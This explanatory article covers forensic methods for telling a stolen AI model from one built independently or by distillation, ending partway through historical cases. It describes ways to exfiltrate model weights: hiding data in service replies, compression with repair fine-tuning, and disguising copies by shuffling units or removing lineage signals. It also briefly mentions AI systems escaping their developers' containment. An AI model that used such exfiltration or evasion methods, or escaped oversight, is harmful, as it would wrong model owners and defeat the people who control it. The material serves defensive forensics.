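# How to tell a stolen frontier AI model from one built independently or by distillation

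## What are the possible explanations when two models look alike?

An AI model's provenance is its origin, meaning which earlier model, if any, its internal numbers came from and which earlier models produced answers that it learned from. Disputes over provenance matter most for frontier models, which RAND, an American research institute, defines as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. Training one is expensive, and anyone who obtains a complete copy can run it without having paid for the training.

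A dispute usually starts when a developer (the owner) notices that a rival's new model (the suspect) resembles its own. The suspect may word its answers in a familiar way, make some of the same odd mistakes, or name the owner when a user asks who built it. Even if the owner's security team searches its records and finds no intrusion, the model may have been stolen, because some thefts leave no log. For example, an owner might split a protected model among several hosting firms so that none of them holds all of it. If those firms secretly pool their parts, each has read only files it had permission to read, and the suspect may be the first evidence of the theft.

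### Weights, descendants and students

A large language model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the model predicts text well. Most of the expense goes into finding good weights, but the finished weights are easy to move. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 has 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each. These would take up 3.6 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive.

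Developers routinely alter finished weights. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, for example to give a general model a specialty or a different manner, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Quantization stores each weight at lower precision, such as 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. Either step produces a weight descendant. Nearly every number in its file can differ from the original, but most of its abilities still come from the original training.

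A developer can distill a model without having its weights. The developer sends a large number of questions to the model, called the teacher, collects the answers, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar ones. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that Google researchers first developed the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that one common use today is to make synthetic training data. She added that people in the field largely accept distillation by researchers who are not trying to build a commercial competitor to the teacher. A rival that distills a model copies only its answers, though it may still break the owner's terms of service.

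### Seven explanations for one resemblance

| Explanation | What the rival obtained from the owner | Whose weights answer the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights, run as they are | The full weights | The owner's |
| Stolen weights, altered | The full weights | A descendant of the owner's |
| Stolen weights as a private teacher | The full weights | The rival's own |
| Distillation | Answers, directly or through third parties | The rival's own |
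| Shared public ancestor | Nothing private | A descendant of public weights that the owner also used |
| Routing | Access to the owner's service | The owner's, on the owner's machines |
| Independent training on similar data | Nothing | The rival's own |

A thief can keep the stolen model on an internal server as a private teacher, train a student model on its outputs, and release only the student. The student contains none of the owner's weights, so even a complete inspection of its weights would find no sign that they were copied. From the outside, it looks like a product of ordinary distillation. The thief has some advantages over an ordinary distiller. It can query the stolen model as much as its hardware allows, it sees the model's full output probabilities as well as its text, and the owner can't stop it by banning an account.

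Ordinary distillation relies on someone's accounts with the owner's model, but not always the rival's. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial proxy services that resell access to the company's Claude models. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customer requests. A rival can also buy conversations that other people have already had with the owner's model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to stop than direct querying. A developer can also train on the model's answers by accident, because people post chatbot answers all over the web and text collected there for training will include some of them.

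With routing, the rival secretly passes a customer's request to the owner's service and returns the reply as its own. Anthropic alleged in September 2026 that some Chinese labs had done this with Claude, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Routing would defeat a simple behavioral test, because the suspect would match the owner's model on every question even though the rival has none of its weights. The owner can check for routing without the rival's cooperation by putting distinctive questions to the suspect and looking for them in its own incoming traffic.

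Two models may look alike because both companies fine-tuned the same openly published weights. The models are then related, but neither company has wronged the other. Models trained independently can also look alike, because developers use similar designs and much of the same public text. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) cautions that unrelated models may agree on some test questions for these reasons.

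More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A rival might start from public weights, fine-tune them on the owner's answers, and route only the hardest requests to the owner's model. Evidence for one of the seven does not rule out the others.

### What an examiner can see

How well an examiner can separate these explanations depends on their access to the suspect model. Hu and colleagues distinguish three levels. With white-box access, the examiner has the model's weights. With gray-box access, the examiner can send questions and receive both the model's text and the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens (words or word fragments). Services usually report these as logarithms, called log-probabilities, and often only for the most likely tokens. ChatGPT's interface for programmers, for example, returns the top 20. With black-box access, the examiner receives only the text.

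The owner has white-box access to its own model, but the suspect model runs on the rival's computers, and the rival decides what to show. A company that sells a closed model has ordinary commercial reasons to keep its weights private, whether or not it stole them. It also has a reason to withhold log-probabilities, because they help others distill its model. So the examiner of a closed model usually gets only text, shaped by any hidden instructions and filters the rival has added.

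Testing a suspect model from its text alone, without access to its word probabilities, takes longer and is sometimes less accurate. Hu and colleagues built a test from 300 prompts for which the original model is slightly more likely to produce one word than another, then checked whether suspect models had the same leanings. The check took about 14 seconds with probabilities. With text alone, it took about 28 minutes, because they had to run each prompt 100 times and count the words that came back. Using text instead of probabilities lowered the share of copies the test caught from 96% to 81% for quantized copies of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, but raised it from 91% to 98% for copies of Mistral-7B.

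### Why "not unrelated" falls short of "stolen"

Whatever access examiners have to the models, they must decide how strong the evidence from a measured similarity is. They usually start by stating a null hypothesis, the assumption that the models are unrelated, which they then try to reject. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the models were unrelated.

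Suppose the owner writes 20 questions, each with two equally defensible answers, and unrelated models give the same answer as the owner's model half the time. The suspect model matches it on 16. If each match were a coin toss, the chance of 16 or more would be 6,196 in 1,048,576, or about 0.6%. Most statisticians would reject the null hypothesis at that p-value.

But the owner wants to know which relation holds, and for that it needs a likelihood ratio: the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another. Say that experiments on models of known origin had shown altered copies agreeing on 90% of such questions and distilled students on 80%. (These rates are invented for the example.)

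| Explanation | Agreement per question | Chance of exactly 16 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 50% | 0.46% |
| Altered copy | 90% | 9.0% |
| Distilled student | 80% | 21.8% |

The evidence is about 19 times more probable if the suspect is a copy than if it is unrelated, and 2.4 times more probable if it is a distilled student than if it is a copy. The 16 agreements therefore nearly rule out an unrelated model, but they are mild evidence for distillation over theft.

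The first step is also sensitive to how often unrelated models agree. If shared training data raises that rate from 50% to 60%, the p-value for the same result rises from 0.6% to about 5%. An examiner therefore has to measure the rate rather than assume it. Hu and colleagues did this by running their test on models derived from other originals and setting the threshold for a match above that group's typical score.

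Their results can be used to calculate a likelihood ratio for real models. For Qwen3-8B, using only text, the test flagged 93.8% of the descendants that had undergone further training and 1.5% of the models derived from other originals. A match is about 63 times as probable for such a descendant as for a model from that comparison group. The group had no separate category for students distilled from Qwen3-8B, so the ratio does not help distinguish copying from distillation. The test also detects descent rather than theft. Alibaba publishes the weights of Qwen3-8B for anyone to download, so the descendants it flagged were not stolen. Whether descent amounts to theft depends on facts outside the models, such as licenses and who had access to what.

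The probability that one model descends from the other also depends on the odds before the test. If an owner had put the odds of descent at 1 to 100, a match with a likelihood ratio of 63 would raise them to 63 to 100, a probability of about 39%. An owner that screened 200 unrelated models with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% should expect three false matches.

### A stolen copy may differ from the start

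It would be convenient if a thief always ended up with an exact duplicate. An insider with a storage drive might. A thief who must send the weights out over a network has good reason to shrink them first, and Brown and colleagues studied how far that can go. Their imagined attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers' requests, and smuggles the weights out by hiding data in the replies to accounts that the attacker controls. The time needed, in days, is

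T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts under the attacker's control, and s the share of each reply that can carry hidden data. With their upper estimates of 200,000 accounts and a 10% share, and users who each receive ten pages of text and one image a day, the GPT-4-sized model would take about 118 days to leave uncompressed. At one thirty-second of its size it would take less than four.

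Compression this severe damages the model, so the thief repairs it afterwards by fine-tuning. The researchers tested this on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model. They replaced groups of weights with entries from a shared codebook, which reduced the model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, and then trained it on 1 billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. At 0.58 bits, close to the one thirty-second of the original size in the calculation above, the score fell to 48.4%. The larger Qwen2-7B, which received much less fine-tuning, dropped from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits.

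There is less evidence for bigger models. The paper suggests that Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, might shrink 160-fold, but the researchers measured only how close the compressed weights stayed to the originals and did not run the compressed model on any exam. Nobody has published such a test at frontier scale. Even so, an owner should not expect a stolen copy to match the original file number for number, because the copy may have gone through harsh quantization and a round of fine-tuning before the thief tries to disguise it.

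### The public record on stolen frontier weights

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed theft of a frontier lab's weights. Weights of other models have leaked, as with Miqu, a Mistral model that surfaced online in 2024. The closest recent case is Fireworks AI, which runs and customizes models for other businesses and is not a frontier lab. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. Its investigation found that the intruders had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) described the models as unfinished weights belonging to a few customers. Investigators attributed the first breach to a financially motivated criminal group, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole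 data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

In the known incidents at frontier labs, intruders obtained information or access rather than model weights. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts both incidents. The news site Semafor later reported that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to TechNews' *Anthropic 遭出口管制有原因，外媒：中國存取模型釀疑慮* (2026). Such access lets a group use a model, and perhaps distill it, without holding a copy. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a warning about distillation by six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model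 Distillation Attacks* (2026).

Silence from the other labs is weak evidence that none of their models has been stolen. The California broadcaster KQED, reporting on a different kind of incident, AI systems escaping their developers' containment, noted that no mandatory public disclosure rules are in force. If the same is true for stolen weights, a lab could keep a theft quiet, and a lab with no record of the theft in its logs might not know about it.

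## Can reading the suspect's weights prove shared ancestry?

An examiner with white-box access to both models can compare their weights directly. The simplest method is to measure the difference between each pair of corresponding weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes each weight only a little, so this usually exposes an undisguised copy. It fails when someone has rearranged the copy's weights, because a vast number of different arrangements can give a network the same abilities.

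### Different numbers, same answers

A language model is a stack of layers, and much of each layer consists of hidden units. A hidden unit reads the layer's input through a list of incoming weights, computes one number from it, and adds to the layer's output through a list of outgoing weights. A toy layer with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs might look like this:

| Hidden unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights |
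|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1, 0 | 4, −1 |
| Unit 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |

The layer adds the two units' contributions, so their order does not affect the total. Swapping the two rows changes six of the eight numbers in the file but leaves the layer's output the same for every input. Researchers call such a change function-preserving. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 of these units in each layer, and the number of ways to order them has more than 53,000 digits. In many designs, someone can also rescale a unit without changing the output, for example by doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones.

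Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, measured how badly reordering a model's hidden units upsets a direct comparison of weights. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated lists. When they shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of four open models of roughly 7 billion weights each, the similarity between each version and its parent dropped by 0.93 to 0.99, which made the two look unrelated.

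Earlier researchers looked for quantities that such changes leave alone. HuRef, a fingerprint from 2024, compares products of certain weight matrices (rectangular tables of weights), in which simple rearrangements cancel out. *REEF* (2024) works on activations, the numbers that pass through a model while it reads a text. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, tracked how widely the attention weights spread in each layer, and used the pattern to accuse Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from one of Alibaba's. (Attention is the part of a layer that draws information from earlier words.)

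These fingerprints can be accurate. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2025) tested several of them on a public benchmark of related and unrelated models, where HuRef classified 99.2% of cases correctly and REEF 89.2%. *AWM* (Zeng et al., 2026) reported perfect scores for a newer fingerprint on 60 related and 90 unrelated pairs. But an examiner who finds a similarity score of 0.9 still needs a comparison group to estimate how often unrelated models score that high, and such groups are small. Even with no false alarms in 90 independent comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%.

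### A p-value from shuffled copies

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to get a false-alarm rate without a comparison group. The null hypothesis is that the two models started training from independent random weights.

Before training, nothing distinguishes one hidden unit in a layer from another, because all their weights come from the same random source. Standard training methods then apply the same rule to every unit. If the developer had shuffled the units at the start, training would have produced the same finished model with its units shuffled. Every shuffled version of the owner's model was therefore exactly as likely to come out of training as the real one. An examiner can make these versions cheaply and use them as a control group:

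1. Measure how close the suspect's weights are to the owner's.
2. Shuffle the owner's hidden units at random and measure again. Repeat this T times.
3. Count k, the number of shuffled versions that lie closer to the suspect than the real model does, breaking any ties at random.

The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (T + 1)

If the suspect started independently, the real model is as likely as any shuffled version to be the closest to it, so the real model's rank is random. With 99 shuffled versions, it comes first exactly 1% of the time. The p-value is exact because it depends only on this symmetry. Unlike in the example of the 20 questions, the examiner assumes nothing about how similar unrelated models usually are or what data either model was trained on.

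The symmetry has to hold only for the owner's model, so the chance of a false match is the same however the rival trained its own. The owner can therefore rely on a match without trusting the rival's account of its training. The rival can still make the test miss a stolen copy by fine-tuning it and then shuffling its hidden units, because the real ordering of the owner's model would no longer stand out.

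A test with 99 shuffled versions can never give a p-value below 1%, and a p-value of one in a million would take about a million versions. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a faster calculation. They compute the cosine similarity between every hidden unit in a layer of one model and every unit in the same layer of the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. In a related pair of models, unit 1 tends to pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. In an unrelated pair, the pairing is a random shuffle. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the pairing comes to the original order:

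r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

where h is the number of hidden units and d is the distance between a unit's position and its partner's. Suppose a layer has five units, and units 1 to 5 pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4. The squared distances add up to 2, and r is 0.9. If they pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the sum is 26 and r is −0.3. Five units are too few to prove much, but a layer of Llama 2-7B has 11,008. For a random pairing of that many, r would typically stray from zero by about 0.01, so even a correlation of 0.1 would be overwhelming evidence. The researchers then combine the p-values from all the layers. This is legitimate because each layer's units can change order independently of the others'.

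Among 21 open models with the 7-billion-weight Llama design, which make 210 pairs, the tests identified all 69 pairs that public documentation showed to be related. For Llama 2 and its descendants, the fast calculation gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle. When Llama 2 was compared with each of four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88. One descendant, a mathematics model called Llemma, had trained on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 had. On a larger design, the test also linked Llama 2-70B to the leaked Miqu model.

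Comparing the models' next-word predictions worked less well. By that measure, Code Llama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 than two independently trained models differed from each other.

Zhu and colleagues looked for false alarms where they seemed most likely, by training two models with the same design, data and method that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The exact tests gave unremarkable p-values at all four points they checked, up to 18 billion tokens into training, so similar training had not made the weights look related.

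### When the copy has a different shape

The exact test requires two models with the same architecture, and reordering one model's hidden units defeats it. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues built a second test that relies on how hidden units work in most current models. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, called "gate" and "up", and multiplies their results together. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both sets in the same way, or the model's answers will change.

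The examiner pairs the two models' units twice, once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. If one model descends from the other, both pairings should recover the same reordering of units, whereas there is no reason to expect agreement between independent models. This test also detected some altered descendants that HuRef missed.

They had no proof that the result is a true p-value, so they checked it against the 141 unrelated pairs among their 21 models. The results spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should when the null hypothesis is true. That supports using the test at ordinary thresholds such as 1% or 5%. The check can't establish how often an unrelated pair would score below one in a million, because 141 pairs are far too few and many share a model. In the trial with the two near-identical models, the last checkpoint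 scored 0.027, which an examiner using a 5% threshold would have mistaken for a match. Related pairs among the 21 models scored below 10⁻³⁰⁷, so a much stricter threshold would still detect them.

The test also worked on partly rebuilt models. The researchers took Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and replaced the hidden units of one layer with a freshly trained set twice as large. They did this for each of the 32 layers in turn, and the test matched the replaced layer to the original every time.

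The test Zhu and colleagues used can compare individual layers, so it can also show how someone made a smaller model from a larger one. Meta has said that it made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning (deleting parts of) Llama 3.1-8B. Zhu and colleagues identified which layers Meta had probably kept. In the first layer, the 8,192 surviving hidden units were spread across the original 14,336.

### What remains after removing the common part

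Thakur and Khoury dealt with reordering by choosing a quantity that it cannot affect. In most language models, a layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. One weight matrix, W_in, carries the input to the hidden units, and another, W_out, carries their results back. Multiplying the two gives what the researchers call the branch product:

M = W_out × W_in

The multiplication adds up the contributions of all the hidden units, so their order doesn't affect the result. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't affect it either. In the toy layer above, the top left entry of M is 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5. M has 5 and 1 in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row, and swapping the two units changes none of these numbers.

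Branch products can't be compared directly, because training gives even those of unrelated models a shared component along the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The researchers found this component in six families of language models. When they used it alone to distinguish related from unrelated models, a related pair outscored an unrelated pair only 41.7% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

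So they remove it. The trace of a matrix, tr(M), is the sum of its diagonal entries. If d is the number of rows, M splits into two parts:

M = (tr(M) / d) × I + E

Here I is the identity matrix and E is a remainder whose trace is zero. The owner's toy layer has a trace of 5 + 3 = 8, and d is 2, so the identity part is 4 × I. The table compares the owner's layer with two invented layers. A slash separates the rows of each matrix.

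| Layer | Branch product M | Identity part | Remainder E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | 5, 1 / 2, 3 | 4, 0 / 0, 4 | 1, 1 / 2, −1 |
| Fine-tuned copy | 5, 1 / 3, 3 | 4, 0 / 0, 4 | 1, 1 / 3, −1 |
| Unrelated | 5, 0 / −1, 3 | 4, 0 / 0, 4 | 1, 0 / −1, −1 |

Before the subtraction, the owner's layer has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the copy and 0.87 with the unrelated layer. Afterwards, the similarities are 0.98 and 0. The second is 0 because the products of corresponding entries in the owner's layer and the unrelated layer are now 1, 0, −2 and 1, which add up to zero.

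An algorithm first matches each layer of one model to its most plausible counterpart in the other. The lineage score is the average similarity of the remainders over all layers. A score near 1 indicates shared ancestry, and a score near 0 indicates none.

In their main test on language models, Thakur and Khoury trained eight small models from separate random starts, made altered versions of each, and held back three of the eight for the final comparison.

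| Compared with the reference model | Pairs | Mean lineage score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 6 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged | 3 | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned in full | 3 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30% to 70% | 9 | 0.937 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 |
| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 |

The lowest score for any descendant was 0.855, and the highest for any other model was 0.004. Shuffling the hidden units didn't change the results. The gap is large, but the models had only about 30 million weights and six layers, and were trained on simple stories. The 21 independent pairs came from eight random starts, so they provide much less evidence than 21 separate trials would.

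A case study on public models is closer to real use. When compared with Llama 2-7B, its official chat version scored 0.995, Vicuna scored 0.996 and Code Llama scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same depth and width scored within 0.0004 of zero.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than those numbers make it look. Thakur and Khoury declare a match when the suspect scores higher than every unrelated model in the comparison group, and with n such models the p-value cannot go below 1 / (n + 1). With seven models, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Reaching 1% would take 99 independently trained models of the same depth and width, and few designs would have that many. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit because they can shuffle one model as often as they like.

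The lineage score also needs two models with the same depth and width, so unlike Zhu and colleagues' second test, it can't compare the owner's model with a copy from which a rival has deleted layers.

### Why a distilled student counts as unrelated

Both methods treat a student as unrelated to its teacher if it started from fresh random weights, however well it imitates the teacher's answers. The null hypothesis therefore includes both independent training and distillation from a fresh start, so rejecting it rules out both. Weights are far better evidence than answers of whether a suspect is a copy, because distillation can also make answers agree.

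Reordering a teacher's hidden units does not change its answers, and this same symmetry makes Zhu and colleagues' p-value exact. A student that has seen only the answers would have turned out the same whatever the order of the teacher's units, so it cannot have learned that order. Asking the teacher more questions would not reveal the order, and neither would access to its full output probabilities.

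Limited experimental evidence supports this. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002, no higher than unrelated models. But these students were weak imitations, picking the same most likely next word as their teachers 79% of the time, just 1.4 percentage points more often than independently trained models did.

Zhang and Goldstein ran a related experiment with four models of 291 million weights each, one for each combination of two sets of random starting weights and two sets of training data. Models that shared starting weights looked related despite training on different data. There was no significant relation between the weights of models that started differently, even when they had trained on the same data.

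A distilled model that starts with some of its teacher's weights is also descended from that teacher. Zhu and colleagues classed DistilGPT2, a smaller model distilled from OpenAI's GPT-2, as related to GPT-2, and their test gave a value of about 10⁻⁶³. Some other weight fingerprints may separate copying from distillation less clearly. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* that similarity stayed stable under "distillation-related modifications". A match on their fingerprint would therefore need a further check before it could be taken as proof of copying.

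For the seven explanations of a resemblance, a sound weight comparison should come out as follows, assuming that any student started from fresh weights.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Stolen weights, run as they are | Related |
| Stolen weights, altered | Related, unless the changes have hidden the link |
| Shared public ancestor | Related, and both models also match the public one |
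| Stolen weights as a private teacher | Unrelated |
| Distillation | Unrelated |
| Independent training | Unrelated |
| Routing | The rival's own weights do not produce the answers |

If a rival used the stolen model only privately, to distill the model it released, an examiner would have to inspect the models on the rival's internal servers as well as the released one to detect the theft.

### Larger models and mixtures of experts

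Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer holds several alternative groups of hidden units, the experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. A developer can turn an ordinary model into one of these by reusing its weights for the experts and training further, which is called upcycling. Thakur and Khoury's language models were all ordinary ones, as were the 21 models in Zhu and colleagues' main trial.

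Zhang and Goldstein tested several mixture-of-experts models with a method that can start from the embeddings, which lie outside the experts. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token in its vocabulary. For the tokens that both models share, the examiner finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. This rotation should be random if the models are unrelated and almost zero if one descends from the other. Rotating a model's whole internal coordinate system leaves its answers the same, so little in training would cause such a rotation.

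The examiner also looks for the reordering of the n coordinates that best fits the rotation, in case someone has shuffled them. The strength of the fit, c, would be n for an exact copy. The p-value is then at most about

p = n! × exp(−c² / 2)

The factor n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) is the number of possible reorderings and corrects for picking the best one.

In one trial, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave it a different vocabulary, and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The model has 896 coordinates, and the final fit was 325.9. Multiplying the exponential, about 10⁻²³⁰⁶⁴, by the correction, about 10²²⁵⁸, gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶. The new embeddings had lined up with the old ones because the rest of the model still used the old coordinates. After 1.6 billion tokens, the fit was not yet significant.

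The largest models in the study were open mixture-of-experts models from Chinese developers. The method matched DeepSeek-V3.1 to its predecessor and found no significant link between DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot AI's independently developed Kimi K2. It also linked two of Alibaba's upcycled mixture-of-experts models to the ordinary models they were built from. The p-value for one of these, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, was 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹.

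Such exponents can't be taken literally, because the supporting proof assumes that one model's embeddings are still random, as they are before training, and independently trained embeddings could share some structure. In any real dispute, the chance that someone had compared the wrong files would also be far greater than the p-value. The method's perfect score on the public benchmark is easier to interpret, and so is the fact that it found no links between models known to be independent.

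No one appears to have published a test on the weights of a closed frontier model. The main obstacle is access, because an outside examiner would need both companies' weights. Computing power is unlikely to be a problem, since Zhang and Goldstein's method handles one pair of matrices at a time and runs on modest hardware.

### What a match leaves open

None of the three methods can show which model came first. The lineage score is the same whichever model the examiner calls the reference, and Zhu and colleagues' tests do not distinguish a parent and child from two children of one parent. Zhang and Goldstein's method cannot yet reconstruct a family tree. An accused rival could claim that the owner copied from it, and the examiner would need dated records from both companies to settle the matter.

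A match also doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. Thakur and Khoury describe their result as "a similarity score, not a legal determination". The rival may have had a license, or both models may share a public ancestor, which an examiner can check by comparing each model with the likely candidates. It is also possible, though less likely, that two developers used the same architecture, software and random seed (the number that determines the starting weights). Zhang and Goldstein count such models as related, even though they would share no training.

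Failure to find a match is weaker evidence than a match, because heavy retraining can dilute the signal. Code Llama's lineage score of 0.336 was far above those of the unrelated models, but only about a third of what lightly altered copies scored. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *SeedPrints* that earlier studies mostly tested for ancestry after fine-tuning, when detection is considerably easier, and may have given "a false sense of safety". However, Zhang and Goldstein report very strong matches even for models that had trained on trillions of additional tokens. Retraining on that scale would also cost a thief much of the money the theft was supposed to save.

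Severe compression has been studied less. Thakur and Khoury tested language models only down to 6 bits per weight, and even smaller networks down to 4 bits, whereas Brown and colleagues went down to about one bit. The brief fine-tuning that repairs damage from compression should matter little compared with Llemma's retraining.

A rival might also try to remove the evidence deliberately. Adding random noise can ruin the model without hiding its ancestry. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights, two models scored close to chance on the MMLU exam, while the fit stayed above 99% of its maximum. Thakur and Khoury had more success with a targeted method on a small network, lowering the lineage score to that of an unrelated model while raising the network's error by only 1.5%. They did not try this on a language model, so how much it would harm a larger model is unknown.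 An examiner who finds no match should therefore try several tests that rely on different parts of the model before concluding that the suspect is not a descendant.

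## How were earlier copied models recognised?

Three disputes over copied models have enough public documentation to compare: Miqu in January 2024, Llama3-V in May and June 2024, and Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE in July 2025. The clues that raised suspicion differed in each case, and so did the outcomes.

### Miqu: the company confirms a leak

On about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A link soon appeared on the message board 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, the prompt format listed on the model's page was the same as for models from Mistral, a French AI company. The model also did unusually well on benchmarks, coming close to GPT-4 on EQ-Bench and, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected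 powerhouse*, beating Mistral Medium in some tests. People began to guess that "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

These were weak clues, because anyone can adopt another company's prompt format and a good model from any developer can get a high score. A hobbyist who wanted attention for a fine-tuned model could have picked both the format and the name.

Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, identified the model within days. He wrote on X that an employee of one of the company's early customers had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had made that old model by retraining Meta's Llama 2. Mensch also commented on the Hugging Face page that the uploader "might consider attribution". In the statement quoted by VentureBeat, he did not explain how Mistral traced the leak to that customer or whether the watermark helped.

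Zhu and colleagues later used the weight test to confirm that Miqu descends from Llama 2-70B, which fits Mensch's account of how Mistral built the model. But Meta had released Llama 2-70B publicly, and anyone's fine-tuned version of it should match too. To show that the file came from Mistral, an examiner would have to compare it with Mistral's own copy and find that the two were closer to each other than either was to Llama 2. Mistral could have done this privately. Everyone else has to rely on Mensch's statement, which is credible because he had little reason to invent a leak by a customer.

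Miqu is the closest of the three cases to a real theft of private weights. The customer already had the file, so no break-in was needed. Someone had quantized the leaked copy, so it was not identical to the original. Another user soon posted a version converted back to higher precision.

### Llama3-V: the same mistakes on ancient characters

On May 29, 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third developer announced Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. They said it could match leading closed models such as GPT-4V and cost less than $500 to train, according to Plagiarism Today's *Stanford University Students Accused of Plagiarizing AI Model*. These claims drew scrutiny, and several people noticed that Llama3-V resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. A GitHub user named pzc163 described the similarities in a long thread.

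Some of the similarities were in the software. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reported that the two models had the same structure and very similar code, with some variables renamed. They also shared a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and it included special symbols that ModelBest had only just defined. Two teams are unlikely to invent the same symbols, so this is good evidence of copied code. It is weaker evidence of copied weights, because a team can train its own model with published code.

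Other checks used the weights. An account on the website BestHub describes three:

1. Llama3-V ran without modification under MiniCPM's code and settings.
2. MiniCPM's weights ran under Llama3-V's code once the variables in the file had matching names.
3. MiniCPM's weights, with a little random noise added, produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V.

The first two results show that the files have the same layout, so an independently trained model of the same design would pass both checks. A little noise hardly changes a model, so the third result mostly shows that MiniCPM and Llama3-V already behaved alike. It only weakly suggests that someone might have disguised a copy by adding noise.

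Zhang and Goldstein found that adding noise does little to disguise a copied model. Both Llama3-V and MiniCPM were available to download, so anyone could have compared them directly. Both models build on Meta's Llama 3, as their names indicate, so a match between their language components could have had an innocent explanation. An examiner would have had to look for changes from ModelBest's own training.

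The strongest evidence came from one of those changes. ModelBest's model could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of texts from China's Warring States period, more than 2,200 years ago. The research team had spent months scanning the characters and labeling them by hand, and had not published the data. On June 2, ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could also read the characters and made the same mistakes.

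The data was private, so the developers of Llama3-V could not have taught their model to read the slips by training it on public text and images. This makes independent training very hard to believe. Distillation is still possible, since anyone could have downloaded MiniCPM, shown it pictures of the slips, and trained another model on its readings, including the mistakes. But a team building a cheap general-purpose model had no obvious reason to do that. Given the matching code and near-identical behavior, copied weights are a much simpler explanation.

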